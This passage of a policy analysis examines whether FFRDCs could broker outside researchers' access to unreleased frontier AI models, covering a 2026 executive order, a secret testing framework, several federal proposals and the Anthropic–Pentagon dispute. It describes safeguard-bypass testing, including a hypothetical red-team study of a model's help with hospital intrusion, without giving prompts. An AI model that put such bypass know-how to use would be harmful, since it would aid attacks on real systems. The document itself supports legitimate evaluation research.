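Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator, so the figure probably understates what developers did. But outsiders can't confirm fixes that no one has described. The reports also included work by government institutes, which developers do not pay and cannot dismiss. A broker's terms of access could require developers to publish a reply to every serious finding.

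## Who has proposed using FFRDCs for frontier AI, and for what?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published two proposals in which FFRDCs' own staff would evaluate frontier AI models. Nobody seems to have proposed an FFRDC as an access broker for outside researchers studying AI models. The nearest equivalent is a 2020 plan for an FFRDC that would help researchers use confidential government data.

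| Proposal | Who would run it? | What would it do? | Could outside researchers apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | A new Commerce Department FFRDC | Evaluate models, develop standards, advise on exports | No |
| Mingyan Liu's memo | Existing defense FFRDCs | Test models against a classified threshold | No |
| Auditor clearinghouse | A new federal body | Accredit auditors and assign them to developers | Only as accredited auditors |
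| National Secure Data Service | A new National Science Foundation FFRDC | Help researchers link and study government data | Yes, for data |

### The classified test and the 30-day window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 deals with models that have advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It requires the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

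Under the order, a developer can volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not define who qualifies, but it links early access to protecting critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Such organizations would use a model to find weaknesses in their own systems rather than to study the model itself. Section 3 mentions researchers only once, where it lets the government share its assessments with them "as appropriate".

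The order bars reading section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing, but developers may still not feel entirely free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

According to the same briefing, the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the tests. An FFRDC could do that work.

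### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1. Three days later, its staff went over the text with a group of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that those companies agreed to the arrangement but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

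Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Several offices would take part, and the models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Companies that were not invited to the meeting did not know what the framework contained, and even the people briefed on it could not tell who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments.

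Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing these models is more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves out the earlier stages of development, where Apollo Research located the cause of the Hugging Face incident.

Several groups have tried to get the framework's text released. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for records of the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials now decide whose models reach the market and who may use them. The White House can point to the order's rejection of licensing, but the dispute is about how the framework works in practice, which outsiders can't check without the text. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH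 AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president on September 9 to publish it.

Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little. On October 13, Conner (2026) described the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system whose rules were still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents at the end of October, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. That was the latest reported position in early November.

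CAISI, the government's other route into unreleased models, may also have become less open. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, outside researchers, who have no access to the models, have also lost a source of test results.

### A National AI Laboratory at the Commerce Department

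The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory, or NAIL. Nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involve Commerce, which the federation thinks lacks the technical staff to carry them out.

NAIL would have four main tasks:

- developing ways to measure AI models that predict how they will perform in real use;
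- turning those methods into standards that other countries might adopt;
- finding security weaknesses in American and foreign models, such as hidden backdoors and prompts that get around safeguards;
- advising on which models or hardware might need export controls.

The laboratory would do long-term research and respond quickly to new models and urgent security problems. It would also help write the guidelines that federal agencies follow when they buy AI.

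The proposal describes two possible sizes. The smaller, a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is about the size of the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST. It could not cover every task, but it could start sooner and show whether the idea worked. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has a $130 million budget.

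In both versions, researchers would experiment on models that others had already trained and perhaps build some small ones, but they would not build a frontier model from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Computing might therefore cost millions of dollars a year, which keeps the budget realistic. But the laboratory would need developers' cooperation to study anything they had not released, and the proposal gives Commerce no power to require it.

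#### Why an FFRDC?

The main reason for choosing an FFRDC is that the government has trouble hiring the people it needs, which is also why the first centers were created in the 1940s. According to the federation, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. Some also own shares in private companies, which complicates government employment.

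An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service, but it is unlikely to pay five times more. The federation therefore relies partly on the freedom to work on basic questions and publish the answers to attract researchers. It notes that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs despite drastically lower salaries, which makes the argument plausible. However, section 35.017 gives a center no general right to publish, so Commerce would have to promise that freedom in the sponsoring agreement or the contract, and honor it even when a finding was unwelcome.

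The federation considered two other ways to add expertise. Commerce could expand CAISI, but CAISI would still have to follow federal rules on hiring and pay. Congress could create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST. The foundation could raise private money and run fellowships, but it would not do large-scale technical work. The federation would like both of these as well as the laboratory, which CAISI would help oversee.

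#### Eighteen months to open

Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. NIST published the first notice for its cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract on September 24, 2014. The Department of Homeland Security gave notice of its systems engineering center in April 2008 and in 2009 chose MITRE to run it.

These periods exclude the time a sponsor spends winning support and money before the first notice. Even if Commerce published a notice in January 2027, the laboratory would probably not open until the middle of 2028. The federation acknowledges that this is a long time in AI. In February 2026, NIST's only FFRDC was still its cybersecurity center.

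#### What outsiders would get

NAIL would help outside researchers mainly by publishing its methods and results. The prototype would have staff to arrange collaborations with industry and other agencies, and the federation suggests frequent exchanges of information and even personnel with CAISI. But the plan includes no process for a university group to propose its own study of a model and get access to carry it out.

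The laboratory's mission could also affect what it chose to study. Commerce would sponsor it partly to build foreign buyers' confidence in American AI. Good testing might do that over time, but a report of a serious flaw in an American model could reduce its developer's sales abroad, which Commerce is responsible for promoting.

### Defense centers as assessors

Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a narrower role for FFRDCs in the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). Liu accepts the structure of Executive Order 14409 but objects that the NSA both helps write the test and decides which models meet the threshold.

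Nobody outside the process is in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA could wrongly designate a harmless model, which would delay the developer and waste government effort, or miss a dangerous one, which could then go on sale without the safeguards it needed. Liu also worries that developers may decide volunteering is not worth the trouble, because they cannot see the tests or check that the NSA treats every company alike.

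Liu would have the Defense Department use its existing centers as assessors. The memo names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The federation's announcement of its new fellows, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), reprints the memo and its five steps:

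1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department gives the job to a suitable center, and the developer provides access directly to that center under confidentiality terms.
3. The center's staff test the model in an isolated computing environment. They might check whether it can find and exploit software flaws and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them.
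4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report, which states for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or falls in an undetermined category. The report also covers the methods used and the model's limitations.
5. The NSA director reads the evidence and decides whether to designate the model.

The second step makes the center a trusted holder of companies' secrets, as Aerospace was for the missile makers. The fourth step would leave a detailed record, including test logs and code versions, that someone could use to challenge a poor decision, at least inside the government.

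#### The case for using existing centers

Liu argues that the centers would have no stake in the result. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and government agencies fund them, so developers could not pay to influence them. This argument addresses only independence from developers, because all four centers answer to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

The memo's main precedent is FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud computing services. Outside assessors check a service's security and write a report, and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. This supports Liu's case for separating the tester from the decision-maker, but it is weaker support for using FFRDCs because FedRAMP's assessors are typically private firms hired by the cloud companies.

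A second precedent directly involves an FFRDC, the Software Engineering Institute, which helped the Defense Department create a cybersecurity certification for its contractors, including the standards for assessing them. This shows that a center can help turn loose commitments into requirements an assessor can check. But Liu would have the centers apply tests written by other people, which is a different job.

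Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million in each later year. He says the department would need to make a formal estimate. If the department could not find that much, it could begin with a smaller one-year pilot.

Using existing centers would avoid Congress's yearly ban on new defense centers and much of the delay in setting up a new one. The named centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff. But the testing could displace other defense work under the staff-year ceiling, unless it counted as an intelligence program.

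#### Who counts as a trusted partner?

Liu's other recommendation is closer to the work of an access broker. NIST would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, invite public comments, and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The criteria would depend on what an organization does.

Liu argues that without published criteria, the government could end up giving a commercial advantage to companies it already knows. The cybersecurity agency had this problem with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 to work with industry. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The agency never published clear criteria for joining, and its advisory committee later told it to explain how membership worked.

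A university could meet criteria based on function if NIST counted research as a function. But Liu has in mind defenders of critical infrastructure, especially smaller ones that large companies might crowd out. Early use of a model also would not give researchers the right to inspect its internal states or training records. Most outside researchers could not read the test results, because the centers' reports would be classified.

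### Assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh start from a different problem, which is that developers usually pick the organizations that evaluate them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on September 28, 2026, they propose a federal clearinghouse to oversee a market of private auditors.

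The clearinghouse would set minimum standards and accredit auditors that met them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so an auditor could report problems without worrying that the developer would hire someone else next time. The proposal compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies.

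Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to act because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Their proposal would still put the clearinghouse under direct government oversight, so Congress would have to decide how much a president could influence the assignments. An FFRDC would raise a similar question about its sponsor's influence.

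This design solves part of the broker's problem better than either FFRDC proposal does. The company under evaluation doesn't choose its evaluator, and new auditors would have a way into the market. But the fees are optional, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out unless customers, insurers or a law gave it a reason to join.

The clearinghouse would also match auditors with audits that someone else had defined. A university group with an unusual question about hidden reasoning would have to become an accredited auditor and then hope for an assignment that fit. An access broker would start with the group's question and work out what access the group needed to answer it.

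Universities have a place in AI Forge, a research program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI announced in 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026), the program will create a forum for universities, frontier AI companies and defense and security officials. The forum would work on problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no quick commercial return, such as making AI reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. NSF also hopes that people and ideas will move more freely among the three groups. The forum might help researchers find a developer willing to work with them, but it would not by itself entitle them to study the developer's unreleased models.

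### The National Secure Data Service

The 2020 proposal for government data describes an FFRDC acting as an access broker. A researcher studying whether a job training program raised people's wages may need the list of participants from one agency and their earnings from another, each with its own confidentiality rules. The researcher then has to negotiate with both agencies and find a secure way to combine the records.

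The Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking, which Congress set up to improve the use of government data, recommended creating a National Secure Data Service. In July 2020, the Data Foundation's *Modernizing U.S. Data Infrastructure* proposed a design for the service, which would link surveys, federal program records and nongovernment data while protecting confidentiality. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that researchers would get relevant data more efficiently and the public would learn more about how the data was used.

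Nick Hart, then president of the Data Foundation, and Nancy Potok, former chief statistician of the United States, proposed that the National Science Foundation sponsor the service as an FFRDC. They chose the National Science Foundation for its strong record of research oversight and independence. According to the Data Foundation, they also considered creating or repurposing an agency within the Commerce Department, or relying on partnerships with universities. They thought an FFRDC would combine the government's influence and oversight rules with a trusted place for outsiders to work.

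Congress did not create the FFRDC, but in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 it authorized a demonstration project for the service at the National Science Foundation, under the statistics center that also publishes FFRDC spending figures. The project was to test models for a full service, so Congress put off choosing a permanent form and left open the option of an FFRDC.

*Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2023), a report by a National Academies expert panel, still endorsed a data service and suggested that it could also help combine government records with data from private companies. The report's description of the existing system helps explain why progress was slow. The country already had 31 secure research data centers where approved researchers could use federal statistics, in person or remotely. But not every statistical agency took part, agencies had little access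 to one another's data, and no statistical organization had overall responsibility for coordinating access.

A new FFRDC could have supplied staff, secure computers and a single application process, but it could not have overridden the laws that govern each agency's records or made a reluctant agency share them. The Pentagon's data-access pilot had the same limitation on a smaller scale. Researchers with legal permission still could not open some databases.

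Congress could at least change those laws, because most of the records belong to the government. None of these proposals would require AI developers, who own their models, to give outside researchers access to them.

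## Would the FFRDC form suit an AI access broker?

The FFRDC form would suit part of an AI access broker's job. A center can hire specialists, keep companies' secrets and operate without developers' money. But the form neither requires developers to hand over models nor protects researchers whose findings embarrass the sponsor. Congress or the sponsor could change the form to address both problems, though some changes would deter the organizations best able to run a broker.

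### Staff, buildings and secrets

A broker needs people who can tell whether a study requires access to a model's internal activity or only its answers. A contractor employs a center's staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. Avoiding the normal hiring process can save months. According to GAO's *Defense Laboratory Authorities*, the Defense Department's own laboratories took a median of 162.5 days to hire someone competitively in fiscal 2017, and 80 days when they used a special authority to hire without competition.

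A center still could not outbid AI companies for staff. The government approves its salaries, and officials told GAO that university-run centers do not try to match the highest private pay, but offer the chance to do research at a prestigious university. Lower pay would hurt a broker less than a testing laboratory, because outside researchers would bring their own ideas and salaries. The broker might need only a few dozen people to judge proposals, negotiate access and supervise visitors. It would have to bar these employees from consulting for AI developers, although staff at contractor-run laboratories can often consult for industry.

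Some centers can already keep a model safe, as Los Alamos does with its copy of OpenAI's o3. Others may lack suitable buildings. In 2018 MIT considered more than half of Lincoln Laboratory's buildings substandard, and officials at another center said sponsors had sometimes been slow or unable to provide secure facilities.

If the model stayed on the developer's servers instead, the developer might see the researchers' private test questions. Charnock and colleagues discuss secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that could hide each side's material from the other. The enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and they need to become more efficient at large computations.

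An FFRDC's best qualification for brokering AI access is its long experience with secrets. But the centers that hold companies' secrets mostly let only their own staff use them, while the centers that admit visiting scientists mostly offer equipment that contains no trade secrets. A broker would need experience both in protecting companies' secrets and in giving outsiders access.

### Funding and the non-compete rule

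Government funding would stop developers from punishing a broker by withholding fees. But a defense center gets most of its money project by project, and no program office is likely to order a university's study of a model, so under the usual arrangement nobody would pay for the broker's work on that study.

The sponsor could instead fund the broker as a shared facility, with one budget for all its users. That would protect a single study from an official who objected to it, but it would not protect the broker from a budget cut. At a defense center, the work would also have to fit under the staff-year ceiling. The Software Engineering Institute already turns down many requests because of that ceiling.

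The non-compete rule would give developers some reassurance. The Department of Energy's standard clause, for example, bars its laboratories from using privileged information or access to government facilities to compete with the private sector. The missile makers sold mainly to the government, so a ban on bidding for federal work addressed most of their concerns about competition.

AI developers have many private customers, so they would worry that the broker's parent organization might test models for a rival, advise an investor or train a model of its own. The non-compete rule exempts the parent, so it would prevent none of these. A sponsor could write a stricter ban into a new center's agreement, and should do so before the operator has clients to lose.

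### What the sponsor and the public would learn

An FFRDC has to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, which helps the sponsor find conflicts of interest. The same duty might deter a developer from taking part, since the government can be its customer, regulator and opponent in court. Researchers might also not want officials to read their unpublished results.

The sponsor could reduce this problem by limiting the duty to the broker's finances, contracts and outside ties, and by agreeing not to inspect research files. The FAA accepted a similar restriction when it kept airlines' confidential data from its own inspectors. Developers would still have to trust the sponsor to keep its word.

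Government control over publication is the part of the FFRDC form that least suits an AI access broker. Section 35.017 gives a center no general right to publish, and other contract terms can forbid publication. *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules (DFARS), requires a contractor to get a contracting officer's written approval before releasing even unclassified information about its work. *Objectionable Clauses*, a list from the University of Texas at San Antonio, includes another federal clause that requires a contractor to get written permission before publishing data first produced under the contract.

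Universities have complained about such terms for years. COGR, an association of research universities, helped organize an older survey in which 20 institutions looked at 138 cases where awards restricted publication or the use of foreign staff. Of these, 105 involved proposed limits on publication. The institutions were looking for objectionable terms, so the figures do not show how common such terms were among all awards.

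Officials can avoid many of these restrictions. The defense clause exempts some research that involves no protected defense information, if the contracting office has agreed on its scope. Scientists who use Argonne's X-rays for free are expected to publish their findings. A sponsor could therefore choose to have an open broker, but it should have to commit to openness before it knows what researchers have found.

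### Why developers could still refuse

An FFRDC can see suppliers' data largely because the government's contracts with those suppliers require them to give it access. The government generally has no such contract covering an unreleased AI model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the government cannot force companies to hand over models under the June executive order unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some power over private industry for national defense. Becoming an FFRDC would not give a broker the power to force companies to hand over their models.

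Agencies buy AI models, so they could add an access clause to their purchase contracts, as the Air Force did with the missile makers. A developer might accept one to win a large sale. But the clause would most naturally cover the version the agency was buying, not a model still in development or its training records. The government also has less bargaining power than the Air Force had, because an AI developer that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers.

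Developers have agreed to a lot voluntarily. The government's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), examines their models under voluntary agreements. Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer might well prefer negotiating one set of terms with a broker to negotiating separately with many universities.

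Even so, a developer that is free to refuse can block each study beforehand and threaten to leave after one it dislikes. The airlines' data system could lose one of its 44 airlines and still find most hazards, but a broker that lost a leading AI developer could no longer give researchers access to that company's unreleased models.

### Serving researchers as well as the sponsor

GAO links the centers' freedom from conflicts of interest to the fact that they "answer to the government customer". That makes sense when the government wants an honest opinion of a company's product. A broker would also serve researchers, who would probably pay it nothing and could not decide whether it stayed open. If the researchers and the sponsor disagreed, the broker's managers would have a reason to favor the sponsor, because the sponsor could end the broker's contract.

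The normal approval process would make this worse. Defense sponsors approve every project, and at an Energy Department laboratory only the contracting officer can add work to the contract. If a broker followed the same practice, an official would decide whether each university study went ahead.

The sponsor could approve the program as a whole and let outside reviewers choose the studies, much as Argonne uses reviewers to help allocate time on its X-ray source. But the sponsor would then have to answer to Congress for research it had not chosen and might not like.

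### The operator's other business

According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, FFRDCs have no stake in the result. That may be true of the four defense centers the memo names, but it is much less true of the organizations that run them.

Suppose a developer gave Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists a large research grant while the university's Software Engineering Institute was deciding who could study that developer's models. The Defense Department's rules would allow the grant, and the university would not have to disclose it. Even if the institute's staff gained nothing from the money, the university's leaders would have a reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer.

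A private broker might have even weaker rules, so this is not a reason to prefer one. But small ties matter more for a broker than for an ordinary adviser. Someone may later check a center's report and find bad advice about a weapon, but nobody can check a study that never happened because a broker rejected it to avoid upsetting a donor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic sued the Defense Department, which sponsors ten FFRDCs. The department had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), but Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After President Trump ordered agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic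 Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority.

The formal letters followed on March 3. The government had never before applied a supply chain risk designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts six days later, and the courts disagreed. The San Francisco court found that the government had violated the company's free speech rights by designating it over its public comments on the safe use of Claude, as Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

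On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case over its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a law on the security of federal supply chains. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

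A defense center acting as broker could perhaps have kept hosting studies of Claude, since studying a product is different from buying it. But Anthropic would have been sharing secrets with a contractor that owed full disclosure to the department Anthropic was suing. Even if nobody misused the secrets, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have advised it to stop sharing them.

A civilian sponsor would have avoided the conflict with the Pentagon, but not Trump's order, which covered every agency. A private broker would have avoided both. No broker could have avoided the government's export control order over the summer, which, according to De Mooy, shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

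### A university asks to test a model

To see how these problems would combine, suppose NIST sponsors a broker that a nonprofit corporation runs as an ordinary FFRDC. A university team wants to know how much an unreleased model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. It asks the broker for a version that the developer has not trained to refuse requests, with the filters switched off. The team would then repeat its tests with all the safeguards on.

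| Step | Who decides? | Who else could block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the study | The broker, advised by outside reviewers | The university, if it rejects the publication terms |
| Adding it to the contract | NIST's contracting officer | The broker, by not putting the study forward |
| Providing the model | The developer | The broker, if it thinks the study needs less access |
| Running the tests | The team, under the broker's supervision | The developer, by withdrawing the model |
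| Publishing the results | The team, if the contract and access agreement allow it | NIST or the developer, if those terms require their approval |

The reviewers like the proposal, and the broker finds that nobody on the team works for a rival developer. Because a malicious researcher could use such a model in a real attack, the broker requires the team to work on site against an imitation hospital network. NIST's contracting officer approves the study.

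The developer offers to switch off the filters but not to supply a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The team objects that refusals could hide what the model can do. The broker agrees with the team but cannot order the developer to provide anything. After three weeks the developer gives in, partly because the broker has promised to log every session.

The model completes 120 of the team's 200 tasks with its safeguards off, and still completes 46 with them on. Both the developer and the Commerce Department now have a reason to dislike this result. The developer had told customers that its safeguards stopped nearly all such requests, and the department, which includes NIST, has been promoting the model abroad.

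The broker tells the developer and NIST immediately. This is an advantage of using a center, because the people who can repair the safeguards or warn hospitals learn about the problem before possible attackers do.

The developer then asks the team to delete the prompts that got past its safeguards, and the team agrees. The developer also wants to delete the number 46, arguing that it would encourage attackers. The broker thinks the number would not help attackers, but the access agreement requires the developer's consent to publish anything about an unreleased model.

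NIST's contract also requires NIST to approve the paper. The contracting officer sends the paper to another office for review rather than rejecting it. The paper is still under review two months later, when the developer releases the model. The team could test the public version through an ordinary account, but it could not repeat the tests with the safeguards off.

Nobody has altered the findings or broken section 35.017. The team can remove the number, keep waiting, or publish anyway and risk a lawsuit. If it publishes, the developer can also turn down its next request.

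### What could the government change?

Congress could give researchers a legal right to publish after a fixed period. The developer or the government could block a passage only by showing that it would reveal a trade secret or help someone cause serious harm. In the invented case, researchers could publish the number 46 but not the prompts. Developers might share less as a result, particularly if they feared that a court would define a trade secret narrowly. NIST could promise the same right in its contract without waiting for Congress, but a later administration could drop the promise when it renewed the agreement.

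The sponsor could also apply the conflict rules to the whole operator. A university that ran the broker would have to track developers' grants to all its departments, and many universities would refuse. RAND would probably have to give up its Canary project or let someone else handle applications connected with it.

A new nonprofit with no other business could easily accept strict rules, but it would depend entirely on its sponsor. RAND survived its quarrel with the Air Force because it had other clients, and the stricter rules would limit work for such clients. The government therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about an operator with too many interests or one too dependent on it to disagree.

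Having several sponsors would reduce that dependence. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration already share a center. If the National Science Foundation and NIST each paid half of a broker's budget, neither could close it quickly by itself. But the two agencies might take longer to agree, and each might want a veto over sensitive studies. Both would still answer to the same president, so joint sponsorship would not have helped against the February order.

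An outside appeals panel could handle rejected applications and disputed deletions. De Mooy proposes something similar for government reviews of models. Officials would choose from a fixed list of outcomes and explain each decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. If a review ran past its deadline, the model would be released. A broker's panel could have a similar deadline, so that a paper under review for 45 days would be published unless the panel had voted to hold it.

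The panel's members would need to see the disputed material, so more people would know the developers' secrets. Few people have the necessary technical knowledge and no close ties to developers, researchers or the sponsor. The panel could rule on deletions only if the developer had agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

Publishing statistics would be easier. De Mooy wants the government to report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. A broker could publish how many studies each developer and sponsor had refused or delayed. This would show whether such delays were common, though it would not save the hospital study.

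None of these changes would make developers provide models, which only a law could do reliably. De Mooy describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that includes independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. An audit requirement would help the public, but it would not necessarily let a university ask a question the auditors had not thought of.

### A university center or a government office instead?

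The closest alternative to an FFRDC is a university affiliated research center (UARC), a unit inside a university that does long-term research for the Defense Department. Gallo counts 15 of them. In fiscal 2023 their federal funding ranged from $355,000 to $963 million, so a small broker can use this form.

| | FFRDC | UARC | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | A contractor | A university | The government |
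| Who controls the work? | At defense centers, the sponsor approves every project | The sponsor sets the main subjects, and defense offices order tasks | Government officials |
| May it compete with companies? | Not for federal contracts | Yes for science, but generally not for development or production | It does not bid for contracts |
| How soon could a broker start? | About 18 months after a first notice; Congress bans new defense centers | After the Pentagon approves it and usually holds a competition | It already has agreements with developers |

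UARCs have somewhat more freedom than defense FFRDCs. Under the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010), a sponsor may not turn away work from other defense offices without good cause, and the university's board keeps its authority. Some UARCs also start their own projects. Officials at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told GAO that the laboratory had begun research on naval defense before the Navy agreed to fund any of it.

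Under the plan, when the department makes an exception to its limits on competition, a UARC that offers its capabilities to one company must offer them equally to all potential industry partners. This rule is worth copying. A broker could promise every developer the same terms, so that none could buy more lenient treatment.

The Pentagon would also find it easier to create a UARC than an FFRDC. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred it from starting new FFRDCs, but it was setting up a UARC at the University of Alaska when GAO studied the system in 2018.

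The Department of Defense calls its university affiliated research centers (UARCs) "honest brokers", but they still have a defense sponsor. A UARC would have faced the same trouble over Anthropic as a defense FFRDC, and its freedom to compete for research contracts might make developers more cautious. A university with a strong tradition of open publication might resist pressure from officials better than a nonprofit that depends on government contracts, although Johns Hopkins resisted the Army in 1961 and still lost its center.

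CAISSI has the advantage of already working with developers, and it has no parent company with other clients. It can also work with outsiders. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI to test how models handle requests that could have harmful uses. Scale used the questions to evaluate about 30 models. But the government chose the subject, and a broker would need to let researchers choose their own.

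CAISI is also small and unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

CAISSI is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that in October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect CAISSI's findings, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money.

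CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders cannot see what it learns about particular models. They can still comment on its methods. On November 24 it asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

An FFRDC would have some protection from this kind of upheaval. The White House could not simply reassign a contractor's employees, and the operator would normally choose the director. But NIST would be an obvious sponsor for a civilian broker and might ask CAISI to oversee its technical work. The officials who reviewed the broker's work and decided whether to renew the contract would then still be subject to the same political pressure.
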